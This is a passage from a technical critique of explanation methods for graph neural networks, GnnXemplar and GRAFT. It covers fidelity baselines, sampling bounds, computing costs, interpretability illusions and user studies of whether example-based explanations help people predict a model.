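The evidence for GRAFT's clear lead on PubMed and Computers is weak. Sahoo and Mishra describe the comparison as a single training run, but all five GRAFT scores match the averages over five runs that they report elsewhere. Across those runs, the standard deviation was 0.12 on PubMed, about the same as GRAFT's lead there, and 0.22 on Computers, more than twice its lead. On Cora, GRAFT scored 0.775 in another of their tests, using the run they name for this comparison, which would reduce its lead to 0.002.

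Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that this kind of fidelity shows whether the data contain features that distinguish the classes, not whether an explanation reflects what a particular network uses. They argue that GRAFT's estimates are still more faithful because they come from the network's gradients. Using gradients is a reason to expect this, but these scores cannot confirm it.

### How much fidelity is possible without the network?

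The same problem affects rules. If a network is accurate, a good description of the true classes will agree with it, even if the description's author has never seen the network. We can estimate how well a perfect description would score if we assume a balanced test, classes of equal size and evenly spread errors.

On Amazon-ratings, for example, the network classifies about 46 per cent of products correctly. Of 100 products that it puts in a class, a perfect description of the true class would fit 46. Of 100 products that it puts elsewhere, it misclassifies 54, and about 13 of these truly belong to the class in question. The description would fit those 13 but not the other 87, so it would agree with the network on 46 + 87 = 133 of the 200 products, a fidelity of 0.67.

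| Graph | Perfect description of the true classes | GnnXemplar |
|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Citeseer | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| WikiCS | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.97 | 0.93 |

These estimates are rough, and nobody could write a perfect description of most of these classes. But they show that a fidelity of 0.93 on BA-Shapes does not require any knowledge of the network, since the definition of a house would score at least as high. The scores on Citeseer and Amazon-ratings are more informative because the rules agree with the network more often than the true labels do. Those rules must therefore contain some information about the network, including its mistakes.

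Some of that information comes from the predicted classes of a node's neighbours, which the rules take as given. An obvious baseline is the rule "most of its neighbours are predicted to be in this class", which needs no exemplars or language model. Armgaan and colleagues do not report its score. If it reached 0.80 on Amazon-ratings, the rest of the method would have added very little there.

How much these limits matter depends on what the rules are for. A rule with high precision and recall can be used to predict the network's output for more papers like those in the test, even if the rule mentions "gradient" and the network actually relies on "backpropagation". But the rule would fail on a paper that contained only one of the two words, and testing would not reveal this if the words always occurred together in the test set.

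## What the explanation costs to compute

GnnXemplar has to find each node's nearest neighbours, choose exemplars, and have a language model write a rule for each exemplar. Armgaan and colleagues reduce the computation in the first stage by finding neighbours for only a random sample of nodes. They prove a limit on the resulting error, but the proof does not cover the sets of exemplars the method chooses.

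### The three stages

Finding the nearest neighbours of all n training nodes takes about n² distance computations, because each node is compared with every other. For 50,000 nodes, that is 2.5 billion. Comparing nodes only within their predicted class reduces the number to a tenth if there are ten equal classes, but it hardly helps on the Questions dataset, where nearly all users are in one class.

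Greedy selection takes much less computation. The reverse-neighbour lists contain only k × n entries in total, so with k = 5 and 50,000 nodes, computing every candidate's gain means reading 250,000 entries for each exemplar chosen. A candidate's gain never increases as exemplars are added, so its earlier gain is an upper limit on its current one. Gupta and colleagues use this to save more work, updating only the candidates whose earlier gains are high enough that they could be chosen next.

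They timed the two stages separately in Bonsai:

| Graph | Nodes | Finding neighbours | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 0.05 s | 0.005 s |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 0.07 s | 0.005 s |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.39 s | 0.03 s |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 293 s | 0.7 s |

Reddit has about 12 times as many nodes as Pubmed, but finding neighbours took 211 times as long. If the time grew only with the square of the number of nodes, it would have taken about 140 times as long.

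The amount of computation in the third stage depends on the number of exemplars. The language model writes a first draft in one call, and each revision takes two more, one for advice and one for the new function. If the first draft counts as one of the five rounds, each exemplar needs between one and nine calls, plus any for the final English version. The prompts can also be long. For a single exemplar in the Questions dataset, 30 nodes from inside the group and 30 from outside, with 301 features each, come to about 18,000 numbers.

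Armgaan and colleagues don't report the time or price of this stage, or the number of exemplars, which would help in estimating both. Ten exemplars would need at most 90 calls. A graph with 50,000 training nodes might need 500 exemplars if its embeddings had hubs like those of other networks, and the limit would then be 4,500 calls. At five seconds each, 4,500 calls would take more than six hours if run one after another. Calls for different exemplars can run in parallel, but the rounds for a single exemplar must run in sequence.

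GRAFT avoids this growth because its language model writes one rule per class and reviews it once, which takes 14 calls for Cora's seven classes regardless of the number of exemplars. Selecting the exemplars also takes little computation, since farthest-point sampling needs only about 10 × n distances to choose 10 nodes per class. Most of the remaining computation goes into estimating each feature's contribution, which took Sahoo and Mishra about 28 seconds for 70 exemplars on one processor core. Their baseline, which lists the most frequent words, took less than a second.

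### Finding neighbours for a sample

Armgaan and colleagues save time in the first stage by drawing z training nodes at random and finding the nearest neighbours of only those nodes. Each sampled node is compared with all n nodes, so this requires computing z × n distances instead of n². A candidate's score is then the share of sampled nodes in its class that have it among their k nearest neighbours.

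With 50,000 training nodes and a sample of 2,500, the number of distances falls from 2.5 billion to 125 million. If the sample size z stays at 2,500, doubling the graph doubles the number of distances. But if the sample is always 5 per cent of the nodes, doubling the graph also doubles the sample, so the number of distances still quadruples. Armgaan and colleagues describe the sampled method as linear, which is true for a fixed z, but they recommend sampling 5 to 10 per cent of the nodes.

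Sampling can also leave the language model with too few examples. An exemplar with 63 reverse neighbours would have only about three in a 5 per cent sample. Finding the other 60 would require computing the neighbour lists of all the remaining nodes, which sampling was meant to avoid. Armgaan and colleagues do not say whether the rules use the full groups or the sampled ones.

### How large a sample?

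Take one node v, and let p be the share of all nodes that have v among their nearest neighbours. In a random sample of z nodes, the expected number that have v on their lists is zp. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such a count strays from its expected value, gives:

probability that the count is off by εzp or more ≤ 2 exp(−ε²zp / (2 + ε))

An error of εzp in the count is an error of εp in the estimated share. Calling this error θ and substituting ε = θ/p gives:

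probability that the share is off by θ or more ≤ 2 exp(−zθ² / (2p + θ))

Since p is at most 1, replacing 2p with 2 can only make the right-hand side larger. To keep it below a chosen probability of failure δ, it is enough that:

z ≥ ln(2/δ) × (2 + θ) / θ²

Armgaan and colleagues use this bound, which Gupta and colleagues proved earlier for Bonsai. It does not depend on the number of training nodes. With δ = 0.05, an error of at most 0.05 requires 3,025 nodes, and an error of at most 0.01 requires about 74,000, which is more than seven of the eight graphs in GnnXemplar's tests contain.

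Even an error of 0.01 is large compared with the scores. The average score in a class is k divided by the class size, or 0.005 for k = 5 and a class of 1,000. With an error of up to 0.05, a node with five reverse neighbours could receive any estimate from 0 to 0.055, which is the true score of a node with 55. The bound therefore cannot guarantee a correct ranking of typical nodes. In a class this small, finding the neighbours of all 1,000 nodes would also take less computation than sampling 3,025.

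Sampling is more useful for finding hubs in large classes. Suppose a class has 100,000 nodes and one of them has 1,000 reverse neighbours. A sample of 3,025 nodes from the class would include about 30 of those neighbours, compared with an average of 0.15 per node. The hub would stand out, even though the bound does not guarantee this accuracy. Later exemplars are much harder to tell apart because each adds only a few nodes.

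The proof also doesn't match the score. The proof divides by the number of all sampled nodes, as Bonsai does, but GnnXemplar divides by the number of sampled nodes in the candidate's class, so z in the bound should count only those. In Questions, a sample of 3,025 would contain about 91 users from the smaller class, and the bound would then allow an error of 0.31 for that class, rather than 0.05.

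### From one node to a set of exemplars

The bound holds for one node chosen before the sample is drawn. Greedy selection picks the node with the highest estimate, so it tends to favour nodes whose estimates are too high. In their appendix, Armgaan and colleagues nevertheless apply the bound to the coverage of every possible set of exemplars.

They conclude that sampling barely weakens the greedy guarantee of 63 per cent:

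estimated coverage of the chosen set ≥ 0.63 × (true coverage of the best set − θ)

The left-hand side is the coverage of the sample, which can be much higher than the coverage of the training set. In the seven-node example with k = 2, suppose the sample is d and g. Node e is among the nearest neighbours of both, so its estimated coverage is 100 per cent, although its true coverage is three nodes out of seven, or 43 per cent.

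Both gaps can be repaired with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. Fix a set of exemplars and give each sampled node the value 1 if the set covers it and 0 if not. The average of these values is the estimated coverage, so:

probability that the estimate for this set is off by θ or more ≤ 2 exp(−2zθ²)

The chance that the estimate fails for at least one set is no more than the sum of the chances for each set. If N is the number of possible sets of b exemplars, every estimate is within θ with probability at least 1 − δ when:

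z ≥ (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2θ²)

The true coverage of the chosen set is then at most θ below its estimate, which gives a guarantee about the quantity that matters:

true coverage of the chosen set ≥ 0.63 × true coverage of the best set − 1.63θ

The price is a larger sample. The table uses δ = 0.05 and 50,000 training nodes.

| Sets that the guarantee covers | Sample for θ = 0.05 | Sample for θ = 0.01 |
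|---|---|---|
| One set, fixed before sampling | 738 | 18,400 |
| Every set of 10 exemplars | 19,400 | 484,000 |
| Every set of 100 exemplars | 144,000 | 3.6 million |

For ten exemplars and an error of 0.05, sampling still avoids computing more than half of the distances. For 100 exemplars, the guarantee requires a sample larger than the training set, so sampling takes no less computation than an exact calculation. Smaller samples may still produce good exemplars, because the guarantee is very cautious: it adds up the chances of failure for every possible set.

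A safeguard that takes less computation is to choose the exemplars from one sample and measure their coverage on a second, independent one. Because the set is fixed before the second sample is drawn, 738 nodes are enough to estimate its coverage to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, however many exemplars it contains. Armgaan and colleagues stop at 95 per cent coverage in their experiments, and a second sample would show whether the exemplars had come close to that target, though not how close the set is to the best possible one.

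### Measured time and fidelity

Armgaan and colleagues varied the sample size on WikiCS and Questions. Fidelity levelled off once the sample reached 5 to 10 per cent of the nodes, at 0.75 to 0.78 on WikiCS and 0.86 to 0.92 on Questions. The upper figures match the scores in the main experiments. On Questions, the gap between the lower figure and the best score is as large as the effect of raising k from 5 to 100, so the difference between the ends of the range matters.

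Gupta and colleagues similarly found that larger samples improved accuracy only slightly with Bonsai. These results are better evidence than the bound that small samples are enough, although they cover only a few graphs.

The time to select exemplars rose steeply between the smallest sample and the full set:

| Graph | Nodes | Smallest sample | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 11,701 | 0.7 s | 690 s |
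| Questions | 48,921 | 0.01 s | 41.6 s |

The times for the smallest sample and the fidelities at 5 to 10 per cent are for different sample sizes. If time is proportional to sample size, a sample of 5 to 10 per cent would take roughly 35 to 70 seconds on WikiCS and 2 to 4 seconds on Questions. That is 10 to 20 times faster than the full computation, not a thousand times faster as a comparison of the two columns suggests.

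Another oddity is that the larger graph was faster, which Armgaan and colleagues do not explain. Questions has about 17 times as many pairs of nodes as WikiCS, but its full selection took about a seventeenth of the time. The two graphs' times may have been swapped, because quadratic growth would then account for the full-sample figures almost exactly. The number of exemplars and the share of nodes used for training could also affect the times. The simplest check would be to rerun the published code.

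### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

Another way to save time is to find neighbours for every node but accept some mistakes. Approximate search methods organise the vectors in advance so that each search examines only a small part of the data. Their accuracy is usually measured by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours they find.

Tellez, Chavez and colleagues (2025) organised a competition on this problem for SISAP, a conference on similarity search. One task was to find the 15 nearest neighbours of every vector in a large dataset with a recall of at least 0.8, using 16 GB of memory. SISAP lists the results for 3 million vectors of 384 numbers each, on eight virtual processors with a limit of 12 hours:

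| Entry | Recall | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| hforest (winner) | 0.80 | 105 s |
| SearchGraph (organisers' baseline) | 0.83 | 165 s |
| JLapeyra | 0.99 | 61,433 s |
| Exhaustive search on compressed vectors | 0.52 | 9,410 s |

The winner took under two minutes to process about 18 times as many vectors as there are nodes in ogbn-arxiv, the largest graph in GnnXemplar's tests. Near-perfect recall took 17 hours, which was over the time limit. The exhaustive search compared every pair of vectors, but only after shortening and rounding them, which changed many of the neighbours. The 2026 competition sets the same task for 6.4 million vectors of 1,024 numbers each (SISAP, 2026).

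These results also suggest that GnnXemplar's graphs are small enough for exact search. The exhaustive baseline compared about 960 million pairs of vectors per second. At that rate, comparing all pairs would take 0.14 seconds for WikiCS, 2.5 seconds for Questions and 30 seconds for ogbn-arxiv. Comparing full-precision embeddings would be slower than comparing the baseline's rounded numbers, but WikiCS would still take under two seconds with a tenfold slowdown. A time of 690 seconds on either graph therefore points to an inefficient program more than to the quadratic growth in comparisons. With faster code, the language-model stage would probably take most of the time on all eight graphs.

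For much larger graphs, approximate search has an advantage over sampling because it gives every node a neighbour list, so the language model can use all or most of an exemplar's group. However, the search's mistakes may not be random. At a recall of 0.8, one neighbour in five is wrong on average, and if the mistakes favoured certain nodes, those nodes would seem to represent more of the class than they do.

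Hubs are the nodes most likely to benefit. Many search methods link each vector to others near it and follow these links towards the target. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) studied HNSW, a popular method that adds several sparser layers of links to speed up the early steps. On 13 high-dimensional datasets of up to 100 million vectors, a single layer was just as fast and accurate. They argue that hubs make the extra layers unnecessary, since searches pass through hubs early on the way to other regions. With Euclidean distance, which GnnXemplar uses, visits became more concentrated on a few nodes as the number of dimensions grew.

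If an approximate search visits hubs more often, it may also miss them less often as neighbours, which would inflate their scores relative to other nodes. Munyampirwa and colleagues did not test this. A simple check would be to find the exact neighbours of a few hundred random nodes and compare how often each chosen exemplar appears in the exact and approximate lists.

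## What a set of examples can establish about a model

A rule can agree with a network on most test nodes without giving the network's reason for classifying any of them. Armgaan and colleagues want people to explain a new node by finding the exemplar it most resembles and reading that exemplar's rule. The explanation is correct only if three premises hold:

1. The node lies near the exemplar in the network's embedding.
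2. The network classifies nearby nodes for the same reason.
3. The property that a reader sees the nodes share is that reason.

A reader can learn from a set of examples why the network classified a node as it did if the node is close to the examples in the embedding space, close nodes are classified for the same reason, and the reader has picked out the right property as that reason. Anyone with the embeddings can check the first condition. The second depends partly on how broadly one describes the reason, and the examples cannot show that the third holds.

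### Is the node near the exemplar?

An exemplar can be far from a node it covers. In the seven-node example, e covers the outlier g although they are 14 apart. An explanation could report each node's distance from its exemplar, but rescaling an embedding can change that distance without changing any prediction.

### The same embedding for different reasons

If the final layer is linear, nodes with similar embeddings must get similar scores. Let w be the weights for one class minus the weights for another, so that w determines how far the first class leads. For two nodes with embeddings h and h′:

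difference between their leads ≤ length of w × distance from h to h′

In the toy network, w is (3, −3), which has length 4.24, and "neural networks" leads by 2.0 for paper A. Any node within 2.0 / 4.24 = 0.47 of A must therefore get the same class. C is 0.30 away, so its closeness to A guarantees its class.

Two nodes can have the same embedding even if their inputs differ. Suppose papers E and F link only to each other, and E contains "backpropagation" while F contains neither of the two words used as features. Averaging gives both the embedding (0.5, 0), so the network classifies both as neural networks papers with identical scores. Deleting the link changes E's embedding to (1, 0), but its class stays the same. F's embedding becomes (0, 0), and its two scores tie. Only F's classification depended on the link, although the distance between the two embeddings was zero.

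E and F still share a reason, which is that half of the papers in each one's immediate neighborhood, counting the paper itself, contain "backpropagation". This description is correct and enough for some purposes, but it does not show what would change the prediction for F. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit and leave it to future work. GnnXemplar uses only the embeddings, so it cannot show how features and links interact inside the network to produce them.

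### Keyword or citations?

The published rule for Rule Learning papers in TAGCora mentions keywords and citation links to other Rule Learning papers. One English version of the rule joins the two with "or" and another with "and/or". If every paper in an exemplar's group has both properties, the network might rely on the keywords alone, the citations alone, either one, or both together, and the examples would look the same in all four cases. Checking the rule on more nodes would not distinguish these cases if the nodes outside the group had neither property.

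To find out, one has to change each property separately and rerun the network. The table shows whether a paper with both properties would leave the class.

| Change | Only the keyword matters | Only the citations matter | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the keyword | leaves | stays | stays | leaves |
| Replace the citation links | stays | leaves | stays | leaves |
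| Do both | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |

In the toy network, either paper A's own word or its links are enough to keep it in the class "neural networks". A contains "backpropagation" and links to B, which also contains it. Deleting the word from A reduces the lead of "neural networks" from 2.0 to 1.0. Cutting A's links instead raises the lead to 3.0, because A also links to C, which lacks the word and lowers the average. Neither change alone affects the class, but together they produce a tie.

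On a real network, an experimenter can change the predicted classes of a paper's neighbours only indirectly, through the neighbours' words or links, because the network never receives those classes as input. Deleting a keyword from the paper can also change its neighbours' predicted classes, because message passing carries the paper's features to them. A paper with altered links may also be unlike anything in the training data. A reasonable control would be to delete an irrelevant word from the same papers, or replace their links with those of another Rule Learning paper, and see how often their predicted class changes.

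A less disruptive test is to look for real papers with only one of the two properties, though these may be rare and may differ from the rest of the class in other ways. Armgaan and colleagues report neither kind of test.

### Misleading sets of examples

A clear pattern in a set of examples can also depend on where the examples came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron and tried to work out what it stood for by reading the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

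The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between collections of text. In a collection of Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Examples from only one collection would have suggested a convincing but probably wrong account of the neuron.

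Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest values of a random mixture of neurons | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The random mixtures seemed just as meaningful as the neurons. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the study's four text collections.

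Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the top sentences from different collections can suggest different patterns. The collections occupy different regions of the embedding, so the highest values in each come from different kinds of sentence. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences with the highest values along almost any direction tend to share a topic, whatever that direction measures. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that are not there. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per set on average, and another found 0.56.

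The lesson applies only partly to graph exemplars. The clustering of similar sentences was a problem for a study of single neurons, but GnnXemplar is designed to describe clusters, so a shared topic among neighbours is a finding. It also tests each rule on nodes that were not in the language model's input when it wrote the rule, which gives some protection against imaginary patterns.

A set of examples can show a pattern that is real in one graph and absent elsewhere. Cora's Rule Learning papers might share a keyword because they come from a small community of authors who cite each other. The test papers come from the same community, so they could share the keyword too. A second citation graph with the same vocabulary would be a better test. If none exists, one could hold out a whole region of the graph instead of scattered nodes. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for similar illusions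 in graphs.

Drawing examples from varied sources may help prevent the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top examples from The Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and every set of examples contained text from at least two of those collections. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

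### What the inactive-user rule revealed

The strongest evidence for GnnXemplar comes from the Questions dataset. According to Armgaan and colleagues, both active and inactive users in this graph tend to link mainly to active users. Yet GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users required at least half of a user's immediate neighbours to be inactive. The rule seemed wrong about the data, but it matched the network's predictions well.

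The researchers then drew the surroundings of some inactive users, first with the true labels and then with the network's predictions. The network had labelled many of the neighbours inactive as well. In the example shown, it misclassifies three active users surrounded by inactive ones. About a third of the users it labels inactive are actually active (a precision of 0.68).

This is a discovery about the model. The network's accuracy of 97 per cent would not have revealed it, because a network that classified every user as active would score about the same. No one could have derived the rule from the true labels either, because they show the opposite pattern. Anyone can check the finding without trusting the explanation, by counting the predicted classes of the neighbours.

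It is less clear that the network calls users inactive *because* their neighbours look inactive. One of the published prompts lists user 1920, who is in the exemplar's group and is therefore labelled inactive by the network. Only 43 per cent of this user's immediate neighbours, and 3 per cent of the users two hops away, are also labelled inactive. Inactive surroundings are therefore not necessary for the prediction, and the final rule is false for this user.

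Armgaan and colleagues attribute the pattern to class imbalance. Most users are active, so the network does well by assuming that linked users belong to the same class. The researchers did not test this explanation by retraining the network, and it is incomplete. A network that copied the majority class among a user's neighbours would miss most inactive users, because their neighbours are active, but this does not explain why the network also labels active users inactive when they are next to inactive ones.

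Message passing itself is another possible cause. Averaging makes the embeddings of linked users more alike, so their predicted classes tend to match even if the training data are balanced. Two retraining experiments could help distinguish these causes. Giving both classes equal weight in training should weaken the pattern if imbalance is responsible. Using GraphSAGE should weaken it if averaging is responsible, because GraphSAGE treats a user's own vector separately. Each experiment would need several runs, since predictions for a small class can vary a good deal between trained networks.

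### A planted feature

With a real network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Sahoo and Mishra therefore planted a shortcut in each graph, an artificial feature given to 95 per cent of the nodes in one class and 5 per cent of all other nodes. They then trained a new network on the altered graph and checked whether GRAFT listed the feature among the top 20 for that class.

GRAFT estimates each feature's contribution with Integrated Gradients, a method that raises all of a node's features gradually from zero to their actual values:

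contribution of a feature = its value × average rate at which the class score changes with it along the way

In the toy network, the word "backpropagation" in paper A contributes 0.67 to A's score of 1.33 for neural networks, and the same word in B contributes the other half. Because this network is linear, deleting the word from A would lower the score by exactly 0.67. For most networks, the contribution is only an estimate of that effect.

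The planted feature ranked in the top three in all 11 combinations of graph and network, and first in nine of them.

| Graph | Network | Rank in the target class | Other classes that also list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| PubMed | GCN | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| PubMed | GAT | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Actor (actors linked by shared Wikipedia pages) | GCN | 2 | 4 of 4 |
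| Actor | GAT | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Squirrel | GCN | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Squirrel | GAT | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Wisconsin | GCN | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Wisconsin | GAT | 1 | 1 of 4 |

The feature also appeared in 29 of the 44 lists for other classes. Sahoo and Mishra suggest that the networks rely on it to some extent for those classes too. GRAFT ignores the signs of contributions, so a feature that counts against a class can rank as high as one that counts for it. An auditor could learn from these lists that the network uses the feature, but not necessarily which class it indicates.

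Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that a simple frequency count would also have found the planted feature, because they made it common in the target class. GnnXemplar's language model would probably have found it too, since nearly all members of the class have it and few other nodes do. The test therefore shows that GRAFT can find a strong shortcut, but not that it does so better than a method that doesn't use the network at all.

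A harder test would plant two equally common features and fix the network's weights for one of them at zero. A frequency count would list both features, but Integrated Gradients would give the unused one a contribution of zero, because the score never changes with it. Adding attribution to a set of exemplars can therefore rule out a shared property that the network does not use.

Attribution of this kind can help to show whether a keyword matters, but it cannot measure the effect of the citations, because the published formula covers only an exemplar's own features. Every contribution is therefore zero for paper C, which contains neither word and gets its class entirely from its neighbours. Sahoo and Mishra propose giving a language model both GnnXemplar's description of a class and GRAFT's list of features, but have not tested the combination. Switching off the planted feature in the test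 nodes and counting how many predictions change would be a more direct check than either method.

### Stability across training runs

If retraining a network changes its explanation, the explanation may describe one training run more than how such networks generally solve the task. Sahoo and Mishra trained each network five times with different random seeds, which controlled the starting weights and the choice of training nodes. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the lists of 20 features. The table includes GIN, a network that sums neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them.

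| Graph | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| CiteSeer | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Squirrel | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Two lists of 20 features share about 19 at an overlap of 0.90 and four at an overlap of 0.11. Four is still far more than expected by chance, since two random lists of 20 from CiteSeer's 3,703 words would share 0.1 words on average. But someone who read the list for one GAT network on CiteSeer would know little about the list for another.

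The high figure for GCN on Cora may be misleading. In a repeat of the experiment, the overlap was 1.00, and with lists of only 10 words, the network's retained accuracy varied by less than 0.001 across the five runs. Independently trained networks rarely give such similar results, so the runs on Cora may have differed less than intended.

GIN's perfect score on Squirrel is no better as evidence. Given only the listed features, the network had an accuracy of 0.200 in every run, which is what it would get by assigning every node to a single one of the five classes. The lists were stable but contained nothing useful. Sahoo and Mishra point out that a frequency count is also perfectly stable, because it does not depend on the network.

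Overlap may be low because the networks use different words, in which case different explanations are correct. It may also be low because retraining changes the embeddings, and therefore which 10 nodes GRAFT selects from each class, even if the networks use similar words. The second cause could have a large effect, since random choices of nodes gave an overlap of only 0.12 on CiteSeer even when the network stayed the same. Using the same nodes in every run would separate the two causes.

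The standard deviation of GnnXemplar's fidelity was never more than 0.03. However, different rules can have the same fidelity, and Armgaan and colleagues do not report whether the exemplars or rules were the same each time.

### What people prefer

Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering to compare explanations written as text with explanations drawn as subgraphs. Each person answered five questions, and they chose text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. Forty-five people chose text more often than subgraphs. The preference was statistically significant for four of the five questions. For the other, the researchers deliberately used a small, simple subgraph to check that people were not choosing text out of habit, and 36 people chose text while 24 chose the subgraph.

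The survey measured which explanations participants preferred and did not test their understanding. Participants read on the welcome page that there were no right or wrong answers, and they did not have to predict what the network would do. The texts also lacked the feature information found in GnnXemplar's usual rules. A drawing cannot show hundreds of features per node, so the researchers removed this information from the texts to make the comparison fair. Participants never judged a rule that mentioned a keyword. The result supports describing a large neighbourhood in words, but it does not show that the descriptions are true or that anyone learned from them.

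### Can people predict the model?

A better test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output for cases they have not seen. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls this a minimal requirement for an explanation. In its preregistered experiment, participants predicted an AI's decision in 20 cases from the explanation alone. The cases were split equally between two classes, so guessing would be right half the time.

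*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 trained undergraduates. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000. The prototype explanations came from a model that classifies each input by its nearest prototype, and they included scores for the most important words or variables. Participants made predictions before and after seeing the explanations, which isolates the effect of the explanations.

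Prototypes did not help with new inputs. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. In a second task, participants saw an input with its prediction and then predicted the model's output for an edited version. Prototypes raised accuracy on this task by 9.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 18. This task is closer to what premise 3 requires, because it tests whether participants know which changes matter. The evidence is still weak, because the study included ten such comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 28 per cent chance of at least one result this significant.

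Hase and Bansal describe a failure in which a model classified a review as positive and gave another positive review as the nearest prototype, but marked no words as important. They could not tell why the two reviews were similar or which edits would change the prediction. They also found no evidence that people made better predictions with explanations they rated more highly, which is a reason not to treat a preference survey as a test of understanding.

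Later studies give prototypes some support. *Proto-lm* (2023) reports that prototype explanations helped annotators reproduce a text classifier's outputs better than a random baseline did. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), Ford and Keane asked 98 people to judge whether a network had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, a script unfamiliar to them. Each prediction came with three training images, either the nearest neighbours of the input or images chosen as typical of the predicted class.

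| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Time per image | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

Typical examples made errors easier to spot, because a misclassified digit looked unlike them, though ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. The first result is good evidence for showing typical members of a class, as GnnXemplar is designed to do. But participants were judging whether the network was right, and they could do that mainly by learning what each digit looks like, without learning how the network classifies digits.

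Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing whether prototypes help people predict a model's behavior. They showed 50 people scenes from a driving game and asked how safely an AI driver would handle each one. Half of the participants saw a prototype scene for each of the driver's actions, taken from a version of the driver that chooses actions by comparison with prototypes. The others saw no explanation. Both groups gave similar ratings for ten familiar scenes, in which the AI drove safely. The AI failed in ten other scenes with new road types and obstacles, and the group that saw prototypes was better at predicting those failures.

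All the familiar scenes were safe and all the unfamiliar ones ended in failure, so participants could have done well by distrusting any scene that looked unlike the prototypes. That rule is useful, but people can learn it from examples without knowing why the driver acts as it does. A third group that saw random scenes of normal driving would have shown whether the choice of prototypes mattered.

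None of these studies used graphs. A suitable experiment for GnnXemplar would show people the exemplars and rules for Rule Learning, hide the network's answers, and ask them to predict the class of new papers. Some of those papers should contain the keyword but cite mostly Theory papers, and others should have the citations without the keyword. A comparison group would see randomly chosen papers from each class.
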